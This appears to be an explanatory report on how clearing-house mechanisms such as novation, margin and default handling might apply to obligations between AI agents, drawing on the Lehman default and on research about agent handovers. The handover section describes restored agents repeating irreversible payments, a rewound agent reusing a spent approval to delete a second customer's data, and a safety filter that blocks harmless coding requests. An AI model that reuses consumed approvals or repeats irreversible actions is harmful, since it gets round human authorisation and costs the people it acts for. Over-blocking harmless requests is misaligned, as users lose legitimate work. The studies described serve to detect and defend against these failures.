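# Clearing-house functions applied to AI agents: novation, netting, margin and guarantees

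## What a clearing house does, and what agents owe one another

A clearing house, or central counterparty, becomes the counterparty to both sides of every trade it accepts. The buyer and seller no longer depend on each other. Each deals with the clearing house, which takes collateral from both and keeps paying if one of them fails. *Central counterparties*, a 2013 Bank of England primer by Rehlon and Nixon, traces these bodies to the late nineteenth century, when they mostly offset payments in commodity futures markets. In 2009, after the financial crisis, the leaders of the G20 countries agreed that all standardised derivatives traded directly between two parties should go through a clearing house.

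AI agents are programs, usually built on a large language model, that plan and act for a person or a firm. They call other software, place orders and in some settings pay for things. When two agents trade, each side risks the other not delivering. A hub, a body that would perform some or all of a clearing house's role for agents, might take over some of that risk. How much depends on what clearing does in finance and on what agents owe one another. An obligation here is anything one party owes another, whether money, work, data, or a promise to act or refrain from acting. A party's exposure is what it could lose if another party fails to meet its obligations.

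### One trade from agreement to settlement

In Rehlon and Nixon's example, a construction company borrows for three years at a floating interest rate, but the rents it expects from its houses are fixed. It would rather pay a fixed rate, so it asks its bank for an interest rate swap, a contract in which one side pays a fixed rate and the other a floating one. The bank then looks for another financial firm, a broker-dealer, to take the opposite side. A swap is a derivative, a contract whose payments depend on the value of something else, in this case the interest rate.

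Suppose the swap covers £10 million at a fixed rate of 4%, with payments every six months. The £10 million is the notional amount, which is used only to calculate the interest and never changes hands. If the floating rate for a half-year is 5%, the dealer owes the bank the difference, 1% of £10 million for half a year, or £50,000. If it is 3%, the bank owes the dealer the same sum.

The bank and the dealer are both members of a clearing house. Once they agree on terms, the clearing house replaces their contract with two new ones, one with each member, in a step called novation. The two contracts offset each other, so the clearing house neither gains nor loses when interest rates move, as long as both members keep paying.

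The bank will have many other contracts with the clearing house. Netting offsets them, so the bank owes or receives only the balance. If it is due £10 million on one contract and owes £6 million on another, it has a single claim of £4 million. Two parties can net contracts between themselves (bilateral netting), but the clearing house can net them among many parties because it is the counterparty to every member (multilateral netting).

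Members post two kinds of collateral, called variation margin and initial margin. Suppose that after a year, the market's fixed rate for the remaining two years has risen to 5%. The bank's contract lets it pay 4% where a newcomer would have to pay 5%, which saves it £100,000 a year, or about £200,000 over two years before discounting. Without clearing, that £200,000 would be the bank's exposure to the dealer. The clearing house settles this amount as it arises by collecting variation margin from the losing side and paying it to the other side every day, or more often when prices jump. Initial margin, which both members post at the start, covers losses that may arise between a defaulting member's last payment and the day the clearing house finds a replacement. If rates rise another 0.2 percentage points in that time, the replacement costs a further £40,000.

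Clearing houses require more initial margin on contracts that have volatile prices or would take long to sell. This is sensible for each contract taken alone, but it can be procyclical, meaning that everyone has to post more margin just when conditions worsen, which worsens them further.

If the dealer fails, the clearing house still owes the bank its payments. It may auction the dealer's side of the swap to the surviving members, and it covers any loss in a fixed order called the default waterfall. The dealer's own initial margin goes first, followed by the dealer's contribution to the default fund, a pool that all members pay into in advance. Part of the clearing house's own capital usually comes next, then the surviving members' contributions. Rehlon and Nixon explain that the clearing house uses its own capital before the survivors' money so that it has a reason to keep losses within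 what the defaulter posted. Many clearing houses may then call on the survivors for more money, up to a limit. If all of this money and the rest of the clearing house's capital run out, it is insolvent unless its rules allocate the remaining loss.

Most of the time, the parties make all six payments and the contract ends. Settlement is the transfer of money or assets that discharges an obligation, and clearing is the work done between the agreement and that transfer.

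### Why derivatives need it

Buyers and sellers of shares face the same kind of risk, but not for long. Bliss and Steigerwald (2006), in *Derivatives clearing and settlement*, point out that the few days between a share trade and its settlement are an operational nuisance. Both parties would be happy to exchange shares for cash immediately. They need delivery versus payment, in which each side's transfer takes place only if the other's does. In a derivative, the delay is essential to the contract. The builder wants protection that lasts three years, and no improvement in technology could shorten that. Over that time the contract's value moves and may change direction, so neither party knows at the start which will end up owing the other, and either may fail before the contract ends.

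ISDA, the derivatives industry's trade association, reports in *Key Trends in the Size and Composition of OTC Derivatives Markets* (2026) that interest rate derivatives had $669.5 trillion of notional outstanding at the end of 2025. Contracts with more than a year to run made up 56.6% of that, including 22.1% with more than five years. By contrast, contracts of a year or less made up three quarters of the notional traded in the second half of 2025, as reported in the EU, the UK and the US. Clearing houses were the counterparty for 78.8% of the outstanding notional. That figure includes some trades twice because novation turns one contract into two, and ISDA's corrected minimum is 64.9%.

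Notional amounts overstate what anyone could lose. ISDA reports that all derivatives traded outside exchanges have a total notional amount of $844.6 trillion but a market value of only $22.8 trillion, which enforceable netting agreements reduce to $3.4 trillion.

Clearing also spares members the work of judging one another. The clearing house is everyone's counterparty, so a member need not know who took the other side of its trade. That would suit agents, which may meet for a single task and never again. The clearing house judges the members instead, admitting only firms that meet its standards for credit and operations and continuing to monitor them. Central clearing is not always better than bilateral clearing. Bliss and Steigerwald note that the two have coexisted for almost a century, each suiting different contracts. Steigerwald (2013), in *Central Counterparty Clearing*, adds that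 central clearing concentrates credit, liquidity, operational and legal risk in one institution. Clearing houses have failed in Paris in 1974, in Kuala Lumpur in 1983 and in Hong Kong after the crash of 1987.

### What agents exchange

This report concerns AI systems that can create or discharge obligations, the criterion used in *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026). A crude script that can spend from a wallet may qualify, but even a clever chatbot does not if it only explains risk reports.

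*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, describes some trades that agents might make. One robot pays another for the time and energy needed to do a job nearby. The second robot buys a summary of what other robots are doing, to check that the price is fair. Two personal assistants want the same holiday accommodation for their users, and one pays the other to give way. These examples cover the four things that agents can owe one another: payments, tasks, data and commitments. The durations below follow from how such exchanges work and will vary with the design.

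| What an agent owes | Example | Who bears the exposure | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| A payment | The fee for one query to a data service | The buyer if it pays first, the seller if it bills later | Seconds, or until the buyer pays the bill |
| A task | Testing a piece of software | The buyer if it prepays, otherwise the worker | Minutes to days, and longer if faults surface late |
| Data | A summary of other robots' positions | The buyer until it can check the quality, the seller if the buyer misuses the copy | Moments for delivery, no fixed end for misuse |
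| A commitment | Computing capacity at an agreed price for three months | Whoever relies on the promise | As long as the promise runs |

Paying a fee for a query resembles buying a share, in that the gap between payment and delivery exists only for technical reasons and both sides would prefer to eliminate it. Delivery versus payment therefore suits it well. For a task that takes several hours, escrow can serve a similar purpose, with a third party or a program holding the money until the work meets stated conditions. Alternatively, the worker can post a stake or bond, meaning assets that an agent or its deployer locks up in advance and forfeits on misconduct or failure. In blockchain systems, this forfeiture is called slashing. None of these arrangements needs a central counterparty.

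Reserved computing capacity is different because the buyer is paying for time. Suppose a seller promises 1,000 hours a month for three months at $2 an hour, and the market price then rises to $3. If the seller fails before delivering any hours, replacing them costs the buyer an extra $3,000. This loss is calculated the same way as the loss on the builder's swap, and variation margin could in principle cover it. A large project that one agent hands to another for several weeks falls between the two cases. Some of the delay is time spent on the work, and the cost of having someone else finish it may rise in the meantime.

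Three protocols, or shared technical standards, already handle parts of AI agents' trades. A2A (Agent2Agent), which Google introduced, lets agents discover one another's capabilities and coordinate tasks. x402, which the crypto company Coinbase documents, attaches a payment in stablecoins (digital tokens pegged to a currency) to an ordinary web request. AP2 (Agent Payments Protocol), also from Google, gives a merchant signed evidence of what a user has authorized an agent to buy. These protocols set the format of messages, payments and permissions, but they do not by themselves oblige anyone to pay if an agent fails to deliver.

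### Who the counterparty is

An agent can send a payment but cannot owe one, because it has no legal personality. The party to its contracts must be a person or a firm. The clearest international statement of this comes from the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL), which adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024 and published it with a guide for legislators (UNCITRAL, 2025). The guide describes automated systems as tools with no independent will. The model law has no legal force until a state enacts it.

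Article 5 prevents a contract from being challenged solely because no human reviewed it. Article 7 attributes an agent's actions according to any procedure the parties have agreed on. If they haven't agreed on one, it attributes each action to the person who uses the system to perform it, even if the result surprised that person.

This person will usually be the deployer, the person or firm that runs the agent and is legally answerable for what it agrees to. But the guide lists deployment as only one of several factors, such as who controlled the system's operating parameters and who benefited from the action. A shop that buys supplies through an agent on a cloud company's platform is probably the buyer, since hosting the agent is not enough to make the cloud company the buyer. Gong reaches the same conclusion about finance, where the legal principal remains a person or institution even when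 software carries out the operations.

Attribution is narrower than liability. Article 7 identifies the person behind an action and leaves the consequences to other law, such as the ordinary rules on mistake. Article 8 is in square brackets in UNCITRAL's text because each state can choose whether to adopt it. It stops the other party from relying on an agent's action if the deployer could not reasonably have expected that action and the other party knew, or should have known, that the deployer did not expect it.

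Under these rules, a hub would have to treat a thousand agents with one deployer as a single counterparty and add up their obligations. An agent's crash is not in itself a default, because the deployer still owes the work or the money. Article 8 could cause more trouble. If a deployer could disown one half of a trade after novation, the hub might still have to honour the other half. However, the Model Law lets parties agree to exclude Article 8, and according to the guide, a platform's rules can set how actions are attributed for everyone who has agreed to them. A hub could include both the exclusion and the attribution rule in its membership rules.

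### Three criteria for clearing

Even in finance, many contracts do not go through a clearing house. Under the European Market Infrastructure Regulation (EMIR), the EU's securities markets authority, ESMA, drafts the rules on which classes of derivatives must do so. Article 5(4) requires ESMA to consider how standardised the contracts and their processing are, how large and liquid the market is, and whether fair, reliable and generally accepted prices are available. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) No 149/2013* (2012) sets out the details.

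These are factors to weigh when deciding whether to require clearing, with no fixed threshold to meet. A clearing house may also accept contracts that the law does not require to be cleared. The criteria are still a good test for agents' obligations because each corresponds to something a clearing house must be able to do.

The Commission uses "standardisation" to mean common legal documents, automated processing after the trade, and an agreed timetable for the events in a contract's life. Standardisation makes obligations similar enough to offset. For an agent's task, it would mean a shared specification of what the agent must deliver, by when, how the buyer will test it, and what happens if delivery is late. Transcribing an hour of clear English speech to a stated error rate could be specified this way, but redesigning a company's billing system could not. A2A does not standardise the tasks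 themselves, since agents can use identical messages to arrange two unrelated jobs.

A clearing house's ability to replace a contract after a default depends on the market's volume and liquidity. The Commission asks about the number and value of trades, whether the market's depth is stable over time, and whether the market would remain sufficiently dispersed if a clearing member failed. For agents, this means that enough others, with different deployers, must be ready to take over the work at short notice. A large number of agents is weak evidence of this if most of them depend on the same model and stop together.

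Variation margin requires a price, because the day's loss can't be calculated without one. The Commission wants pricing information that participants can easily obtain on reasonable commercial terms, both now and after clearing becomes compulsory. When a national authority notifies ESMA of a class, it must report how many days in the past year the class had a reliable reference price. Queries to a data service and hours of computing often have a published price, but a half-finished task seldom does. Its value depends on what a second agent would charge to complete it, and that agent may have to read everything the first one did before it can quote.

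Money owed in a common currency easily meets all three criteria. Standard units of computing or data might too, if enough deployers traded them. Bespoke work meets each criterion poorly, though a hub could still hold the payment in escrow. An agent's promise not to pass on a customer's records fits the criteria worst, because no other agent can keep that promise in its place, so a hub could not buy a replacement after a breach.

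## Lehman Brothers' swaps in 2008: novation and the guarantee

When the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008, it was party to more than 66,000 interest rate swaps cleared through LCH, a London clearing house then called LCH.Clearnet. The dealers that had agreed those swaps with Lehman lost nothing on them, because their contracts were now with LCH, and LCH kept paying. It could do so because swaps are easy to replace, unlike much of the work that AI agents might do for one another.

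### How one contract becomes two

Novation of the bank and dealer's three-year swap takes effect when the clearing house accepts the trade. From then on, the bank pays the clearing house 4% and receives the floating rate, while the clearing house pays the dealer 4% and receives the floating rate. LCH's general regulations (2018) release the original parties from all obligations to each other that have not yet fallen due. The bank and the dealer must still settle between themselves any payment that fell due before registration. The parties must also intend to replace the old contract. Steigerwald notes that without this intention, the old contract survives alongside the new one.

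The two contracts offset each other, so the clearing house has a matched book. If the dealer fails, the clearing house is left with a one-sided bet on interest rates.

Novation differs from assignment, in which a party hands its rights under a contract to someone else but keeps its duties. If the bank assigned its incoming payments to a pension fund, for example, the dealer would pay the fund, but the bank would still owe its 4%. LCH's rules make any such assignment void. A member that wants to leave a contract can instead ask LCH to transfer the whole contract, including its duties, to another member that agrees to take it.

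Under LCH's *General Regulations* (2020), the clearing house performs its contracts "as principal", so it owes each payment itself, whether or not the dealer has paid. In effect, it guarantees its members' trades. With an ordinary guarantee, however, the dealer would still owe the bank under the original contract, and the guarantor would owe nothing unless the dealer failed to pay.

This can matter a great deal in a bankruptcy. Braithwaite and Murphy (2017), in *Central counterparties (CCPs) and the law of default management*, describe the case of British Eagle, an airline in a scheme that offset what airlines owed one another but had no central counterparty. When British Eagle became insolvent, the House of Lords held the arrangement invalid because insolvency law had its own rule for setting off mutual debts. An Australian court later upheld a structure in which the contracts were with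 the clearing house itself. UK statute now goes further by letting a recognised clearing house's default rules prevail over much of insolvency law. A hub for agents that only kept a ledger of who owed what would have neither protection, and a liquidator might be free to ignore the ledger.

Novation also leaves traders exposed to each other until the clearing house steps in, according to *Novation*, a note from the Australian exchange ASX. Some clearing houses avoid this with an open offer, a standing promise to become the counterparty to any trade that meets set conditions. The clearing house then becomes a party as soon as the two sides agree, so there is no earlier contract to discharge. LCH uses open offers for some shares and listed interest rate products, but swaps reach it after the dealers have agreed them.

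ICMA, a trade association for the bond and repo markets, calls the interval between a trade and the clearing house's acceptance of it the counterparty gap. It reports that some clearing houses have widened this gap by becoming the counterparty when they accept the trade's details rather than at the moment of trade, presumably because an open offer binds them to trades they have not checked. An open offer would still suit agents that buy and sell within seconds, since a job could be over before a hub had approved it. The hub would then have to check beforehand, by setting limits on what each deployer's agents may trade.

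### Closing out Lehman's swaps

Nobody at LCH knew on the Monday morning whether Lehman would pay. De Terán (2008), who reported on the default for the newspaper Financial News, writes that Lehman had met its margin calls at LCH's Paris arm at 07:00. In London, however, LCH declared two Lehman companies in default at 09:15, and by 09:40 six traders from its member banks had begun to hedge Lehman's swaps.

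The portfolio had a notional value of $9 trillion and contained 66,390 trades in five major currencies, according to LCH.Clearnet's *$9 trillion Lehman OTC interest rate swap default successfully resolved* (2008). It was too large to sell quickly, but most of the risk came from a few broad movements in interest rates, which a trader can offset with a much smaller number of new swaps that gain when the portfolio loses. The member banks took turns keeping traders ready for this task. These traders worked with LCH's own risk staff under confidentiality rules, reviewed the position daily and added hedges as the markets moved.

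LCH.Clearnet (2008) reported that by 23 September its risk exposure from the whole Lehman default, which covered futures, shares and bonds as well as swaps, had fallen by more than 90%. From 24 September to 3 October it auctioned the hedged swaps in five portfolios, one for each currency. Surviving members won all five and took over Lehman's side of every trade, so LCH's book was matched again eighteen days after the default.

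Axe, by then LCH's chief executive, told a US Senate committee that LCH had used 35% of Lehman's margin and returned the remainder, more than $850 million, to the administrators (*Building the New Derivatives Regulatory Framework*, 2011). Those figures imply that closing out the default cost about $460 million. *The Lehman Case*, from the clearing houses' own association, CCP Global, puts the initial margin behind the swaps at $2 billion, and 35% of that would be $700 million. The two estimates differ, but under either one LCH did not need the default fund.

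The 35% figure is LCH's own, which Braithwaite and Murphy take from evidence it gave to a House of Lords committee in 2010. Cunliffe (2018), then a deputy governor of the Bank of England, put it at around a third in *Central clearing and resolution*. He contrasted this with Lehman's uncleared derivatives, on which counterparties filed claims of $51 billion and waited four years for the first payments. Some of that contrast must come from the contracts themselves, since LCH accepted only swaps that met its eligibility criteria. But Cunliffe also says that, with one minor exception, the clearing houses in Europe, the US and Asia where Lehman had portfolios closed out its positions without exhausting the margin they held.

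### Lehman's clients

Lehman had also traded futures and options for clients such as hedge funds, and these positions were far harder for LCH to handle. When a member fails, the clearing house usually separates the clients' positions from the member's own and moves the clients' positions to another member. LCH's staff found that Lehman had mixed at least some of its clients' positions with its own, and they could not tell them apart without Lehman's records.

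de Terán describes how they tried to get them. Lehman's traders did not answer the telephone. The administrators, from the accountants PwC, met LCH on Monday afternoon, and that night LCH's staff received reams of coded printouts when they needed digital files and the key to the codes. Someone had blocked the computer ports in Lehman's offices. On Tuesday LCH reached the data through Lehman's broker-dealer in New York, which was still operating. By then it had lost about 36 hours, and the first clients moved on Wednesday.

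LCH also had to check each move, because it had calculated its collateral on the net of everything in the account, and taking out one client's position could leave the rest with too little cover. Roger Liddell, LCH's chief executive at the time, said that spare margin from its other markets had given it time to do this. Otherwise it would have had to close out every position in the account and leave many clients unhedged. The transfers seem to have been easier at Eurex Clearing, the German exchange's clearing house. The Trade reported that Eurex Clearing had moved 99% of Lehman's customer positions by Friday, 19 September.

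The clients' difficulty comes partly from who has a contract with whom. Under LCH's 2020 rules, only members benefit from its promise, and a client has to claim through its member. European law now requires clearing houses to have procedures for transferring clients' positions when a member fails. Small deployers would probably use a hub for agents in the same way, through a larger member firm. The hub would need to keep its own record of which jobs and payments belonged to which deployer, in case that firm failed.

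### Why other dealers could step in

In a swap, Lehman promised to pay sums of money on known dates, based on a published interest rate. It makes no difference to the bank whether Lehman or another dealer pays. Similarly, in UK law, *Recognition requirements applying to clearing houses* provides for a "corresponding contract", which has the same terms as the defaulter's trade except for the price, but with the buyer and seller reversed. The two contracts cancel out except for the difference in price, which somebody has to pay.

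LCH also needed other dealers to help in the worst month that most of them could remember, but contracts required most of this help. Axe told the senators that members of LCH's swap service had to help hedge a failed member's portfolio, supply the trades needed for the hedge and bid in the auctions. If the bids fell short, they had to accept a share of the swaps anyway. LCH regularly tested their ability to do all this. Axe had a reason to stress these duties, because he was arguing against American proposals to admit members without them. But de Terán's reporting from 2008 describes the same commitments, and the traders did turn up on the Monday morning.

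### Guaranteeing the work or guaranteeing money

A hub could take over an agent's payment obligation unchanged. Suppose one deployer's agent owes another deployer's agent $500 at the end of the month. After novation, the hub owes the $500, and the first deployer owes the hub. If the first deployer goes bankrupt, the creditor still receives the $500. The hub loses at most $500, and this maximum was known from the start.

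Suppose a law firm's agent hires a translation company's agent to translate 300 pages by Friday for $2,000. With novation, the hub owes the law firm a translation, and the translation company owes the hub the same translation. On Thursday the company collapses. The hub finds another translator who will do the job overnight for $3,500, starting from scratch because transferring half-finished work is a separate problem. The law firm pays its $2,000, and the hub takes the remaining $1,500 from the failed company's collateral. LCH did the same with Lehman's swaps on a much larger scale.

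If no one else can do the work by Friday, the hub is itself in breach of contract. The amount it owes then depends on how much the delay costs the law firm, which can't be estimated from the price of the job and might be nothing or a $50,000 deal.

The hub could instead promise money from the start, refunding the $2,000 if the translation does not arrive and paying up to $3,000 for losses. This would be insurance rather than novation, because the contract for the translation stays between the law firm and the company. As an insurer, the hub has no matched book. Its promise is backed by the premiums it collects and a claim against a company that has just failed. If 2% of such jobs fail and every failure costs the full $5,000, the hub must charge $100 a job to break even. It also has to decide whether the work failed and how much the customer lost, whereas LCH never had to work out what a missed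 swap payment had cost the bank, because it made the payment itself.

Guaranteeing performance is a different business from guaranteeing compensation. A customer with a performance guarantee gets what it ordered, such as a translation, while one with a compensation guarantee gets money and may still need the translation.

### Passing work through without inspecting it

Clearing houses sometimes handle commodities as well as money. LCH's *General Regulations* (2009) require a member that has sold a commodity to deliver it to the clearing house, which must deliver it to a member that has bought. LCH can instead tell the seller to deliver straight to the buyer, and that delivery discharges both obligations. LCH has no duty to check the delivery notice or accompanying documents. If the exchange's rules allow the buyer to reject them, LCH can in turn reject them against the seller. A buyer who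 has not objected by ten o'clock on the next business day is generally taken to have received papers that comply.

A hub could copy much of this for agents' tasks. The worker's agent would send its output directly to the buyer, who would have a fixed time to run an agreed test and reject the work if it failed. The hub would pass any rejection back to the worker, so its book would stay matched without anyone there reading the work. But commodities come in standard lots, and exchange rules define proper delivery, whereas a translation can pass an automated check and still contain an error that is discovered in court two years later. Under a rule like LCH's, the buyer would bear that loss. The rule also doesn't help when the worker has disappeared and there is nothing to deliver.

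Resellers already stand between strangers in this way, buying from a supplier and selling to a customer in their own name. A merchant of record does something similar for online sales of another company's product. It is the seller on the customer's receipt, takes the payment, and handles sales tax and refunds. Each has a contract with both sides, and a customer with a complaint has one firm to go to. As with an open offer, the supplier and customer have no earlier contract with each other to discharge.

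But a reseller is only somewhat like a clearing house. It picks its suppliers, charges more than it pays, and usually answers a failure with a refund. A refund on a $30 piece of software leaves the customer about as well off as before the purchase, so a reseller would suit agents that sell data or access to a service. A building contractor, who answers for what the subcontractors do, is a better comparison for commissioned work. A contractor visits the site, can recognize a badly built wall and can hire another bricklayer. A hub that took over tasks by novation would need comparable skill in every kind of task it accepted.

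### Should a hub novate agents' trades?

The case for a hub is strongest where agents hire other agents. A travel company's agent might commission an itinerary from a second firm's agent, which buys hotel data from a third. If the third firm fails, the second may be unable to deliver, and the travel company suffers because of a business it has never heard of. Steigerwald describes the same hidden chains among dealers, where even a firm with perfectly balanced trades depends on everyone it has traded with. With a hub, each firm has a contract only with the hub, which bears the loss if another firm fails.

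The parties would also have one form of contract and one place to claim, which matters most for small sums. A $40 job is too small to justify drafting a contract with an unknown foreign company, let alone suing on it. Without a common counterparty, many such trades would go ahead on trust alone or not happen, and the business would go to large, well-known platforms. Since the hub would owe performance on every trade, it would have good reason to keep proper records and take enough collateral.

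The main objection is that the hub becomes liable for work it can neither inspect nor replace. LCH could value Lehman's swaps from market prices on any day, but a hub has no comparable way of knowing on Wednesday whether a translation due on Friday is going well. The buyer can judge this better because it chose the worker and knows what the work is for, but novation gives the buyer less reason to choose carefully.

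Aronoff, Townsend and Virza (2026), in *RepoMech*, raise this worry even about repos, short-term loans in which the borrower sells US government bonds and agrees to buy them back. They argue that novation moves the risk of default onto the clearing house and removes the traders' incentive to assess one another. They propose instead to link offsetting trades into chains and net them, while leaving each party exposed to those it originally dealt with. If one party fails, the contracts revert to what it had agreed with its neighbours in the chain. If leaving the risk with the original parties is worthwhile for government bonds, it is more so for commissioned work, where much more depends on who does it.

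This objection seems to me decisive for one-off work, and a hub that covers such work should sell compensation up to a stated limit and describe it as compensation. The objection is weaker for standard tasks, such as transcribing clear speech or supplying an hour of computing, which many firms can do and a buyer can check quickly. A hub could novate contracts for these tasks if it copied the part of LCH's rulebook that Axe was defending. Other suppliers would have to agree in advance to bid for a failed member's jobs, and to take a share of them if the bids fell short.

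Even with one-off work, part of the obligation becomes suitable for novation later. Once the law firm has accepted its translation, only a debt of $2,000 remains. The hub can take that over as easily as any other debt, so the translation company would no longer have to worry about whether the law firm will pay.

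## Moving a failed agent's unfinished work to another agent

A hub that guarantees a task needs a way to get the work finished if the agent doing it stops. Many agents stopped at once on the evening of 12 June 2026, when the AI company Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two models it had released three days earlier. At 5:21 pm Eastern Time, Anthropic had received a US government order barring all foreign nationals from using either model, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone, according to *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026).

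### What stopped, and what replaced it

That night, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The replies stopped at 9:59 pm, more than four and a half hours after the order arrived. He then got an error message with an instruction to use Claude Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model that the order did not cover.

Companies that had built Fable 5 into their products handled its loss differently. On GitLab, a platform for software developers, people who selected the model in the agent chat got an error and had to pick another by hand, according to GitLab's incident record *Duo - Claude Fable is not working* (2026). Notion, which makes workplace software, moved its customers' custom agents to Opus 4.8. Its incident stayed open for 18 days and 19 hours, according to *Notion Status* (2026), Pulsetic's copy of Notion's status page.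 Cosmic, a content-management company, claims in *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back* that it rerouted every agent automatically with no downtime, though this is its own account of its service.

It is harder to establish how much running work people lost. Vercel's *Claude Fable 5 now available on AI Gateway* had promoted the model for runs lasting several days, with sub-agents working in parallel, so some jobs that began on release day were probably still running on the Friday. GitLab's and Notion's incident records give no figure for interrupted jobs. One developer, Rezvani (2026), complained in *Fable 5 / Anthropic and US Government* that the cut-off came mid-build. Files an agent had already saved would have survived, and so would its conversation if the platform stored it. A command the agent had just sent is a harder case, because nobody can tell from the agent's side whether it took effect.

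The US Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5*), and access returned the next day. The model returned with a new safety filter that blocks harmless coding requests more often than before and sends all blocked requests to Opus 4.8. A job on Fable 5 can therefore change models partway through even when nothing has gone wrong.

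None of this was a default, and many deployers could carry on by changing one setting. If the deployer itself collapses, another firm's agent has to take over a job that firm has never seen.

### The steps of a handover

Someone first has to notice the failure. A withdrawn model returns an error, but an agent that is doing the job badly may go on reporting progress. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) lists some warning signs: the agent falls behind the agreed pace, overspends its budget, submits an intermediate result that fails a check, or stops replying. The paper proposes a framework for how agents should hand work to one another, including switching agents mid-task.

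The next step is to stop the old agent and revoke its credentials, the keys and tokens that let it act on other systems. This is necessary even if the agent appears to have stopped for good. Fable 5 came back after 18 days, and an agent that resumed its old job then might have been doing the same work as its replacement. Tomašev and colleagues would cancel permissions along the whole chain, including those of any sub-agents.

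Nobody can establish which actions have already taken effect until then, because the list could grow while someone is compiling it. The bank's or supplier's records are better evidence than the agent's memory, which may not include its last action.

After that the hub can transfer the working state (files, history, decisions the customer has made) and bring in a substitute. Tomašev and colleagues suggest auctioning the task again or naming a backup agent in the original contract. The backup would automatically take over the task and its payment if the first agent missed a checkpoint. They would allow automatic reassignment only for work that can be undone. A failure in critical, irreversible work should stop the job or bring in a human. They also want waiting periods or rising fees to keep a task from bouncing between agents that are barely qualified to do it.

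The last step is to pay any difference in price. Tomašev and colleagues would charge it to the agent that defaulted, which works only if its deployer is solvent or has put money aside.

### Why a restart can pay twice

Many agent frameworks save checkpoints, which are copies of an agent's state that it can restart from after a crash. Restoring a checkpoint doesn't reverse payments the agent has already made. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that sends Bob $500 and then crashes. It restarts from a checkpoint saved before the payment, has no record of it, and pays again.

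Banks and payment companies guard against this by giving each payment a reference number and ignoring a second request with the same number. An ordinary program sends the same number when it retries, but an agent built on a language model writes the request again from scratch and may make up a new number. The bank would then treat the request as a new payment, and Bob would receive $1,000.

Zheng and colleagues tested this with the coding agent Claude Code, running on the open model Qwen3-32B and connected to simulated services. All ten runs restored from a checkpoint repeated the action, compared with none of the ten runs without a restore. They had placed the checkpoint just before the irreversible step, so the test shows what happens when a crash comes at the worst moment but doesn't measure how often that happens. But a dishonest payee who runs one of the services the agent calls could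 cause the crash deliberately and more than once. The researchers also looked at 12 agent frameworks and found none that guarantees a tool call takes effect exactly once. Users of these frameworks had reported repeated emails and charges.

A used approval can become usable again in the same way. Suppose a manager approves the deletion of one customer's data, the agent deletes it, and an employee rewinds the agent to the moment after the approval. The agent again holds an approval that looks unused, and the employee can have the agent use it to delete another customer's data. Both attempts at this succeeded when the server checked only that the approval was genuine, but failed when the server kept a list of used approvals.

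Both problems need a record outside the agent. *ACRFence* is a design for one, which Zheng and colleagues had not yet built. It would log every irreversible action, and after a restore a second language model would compare each new request with the log. If the two matched in substance, the agent would get the stored reply and no second payment would go out; otherwise the request would wait for explicit permission. The second model could make mistakes. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) describes a related tool, Crab, which also feeds stored replies to a restored agent. For payments it can foresee, a hub could more simply issue the reference numbers itself when it accepts the job. Any agent that took over would then use the same number, and the bank would refuse the duplicate.

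A new agent that reads good notes is much less likely to repeat an action, but it can still do so. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (Li, Maeda and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 19 simulated jobs in which the notes plainly recorded that an address change was complete. In two of the 114 continuations, both on the same job, the model changed the address again. Repeating an address change is harmless, but a hub would not want payments to be repeated at that rate, which is one in 57.

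### How much a successor can use

Most measurements of handovers come from programming, where automated tests can check whether the job is finished. The case most like the move from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 is a stronger model handing over to a weaker one, which can work well if the switch comes late. *AgentBaton* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 113 long programming tasks. When GPT-5.6 Sol did the first 60% of the work and the much smaller Qwen 3.8 27B did the rest, they solved 67.3% of the tasks, against 68.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol alone. When the switch came at 30%, they solved only 56.6%.

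Handing a weaker model's unfinished work to a stronger model is often worse than having the stronger model start again. In *The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Nacson and colleagues, 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 began each task, and Claude Opus 4.7 then took over with the files and full history. The pair solved 69.2% of the tasks at $1.61 each. Letting Opus 4.7 start over would have solved 79.2% at $0.90 each, including the cost of the abandoned work. These restart figures were calculated by combining separate runs of the two models. For a pair of GPT models, restarting cost more than continuing ($0.51 against $0.36) but solved 83.7% of the tasks instead of 67.5%.

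How much a successor should take over depends on why the first agent failed. A government order to stop an agent is no reason to doubt the work it has already done, so the successor should probably take all of it, including the history. If the agent stopped because the task was too hard for it, its history may mislead a better successor. For the GPT pair, keeping the files and dropping the history recovered most of the quality that a restart would have given. These results cover only planned switches, and an agent that breaks down unexpectedly may leave its files in a worse state.

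Successors also struggle to work out the current state of the job. In the simulated jobs of Li, Maeda and colleagues, GPT-5.4 did best of the six models, yet it met every requirement in only 57.9% of cases when given the full history. Telling it the correct state of the job raised this to 85.3%, though that also revealed part of the answer. Notes with a fixed structure did better than a prose summary, at 52.1% against 42.8%.

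KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, found that notes and logs reduced a successor's effort more reliably than they improved its chance of finishing the job. They interrupted small open models partway through programming tasks. Of the 110 cases that still needed work, successors given only the files completed 13.6% to 23.6%, depending on the model. The best form of handover record raised this to 23.6% to 28.2%. Across all cases, a record of the earlier work cut the median number of steps by 20% to 59%. The best current models would finish more, but the saving in steps is reason enough for a hub to require members to keep structured notes as they work, since a deployer that has collapsed won't write them afterwards.

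### Finishing a $1,500 job

Suppose a company hires another firm's agent to move its customer records to a new database for $1,500, and that firm collapses when the job is 60% done. A substitute charges the same rates, plus $150 to inspect the finished work. If it can use all of that work, the remaining 40% of the job costs $600. If it can use half, the remaining 70% costs $1,050. If it can use none, the whole job costs another $1,500.

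The loss also depends on what the company has already paid. The table compares a buyer who owes nothing until the job is complete with one who has paid $900 for the first 60%.

| Finished work the substitute can use | Inspection and completion | Cost above $1,500 if the buyer has paid nothing | Cost above $1,500 if the buyer has paid $900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | $750 | None, with $750 left over | $150 |
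| Half | $1,200 | None, with $300 left over | $600 |
| None | $1,650 | $150 | $1,050 |

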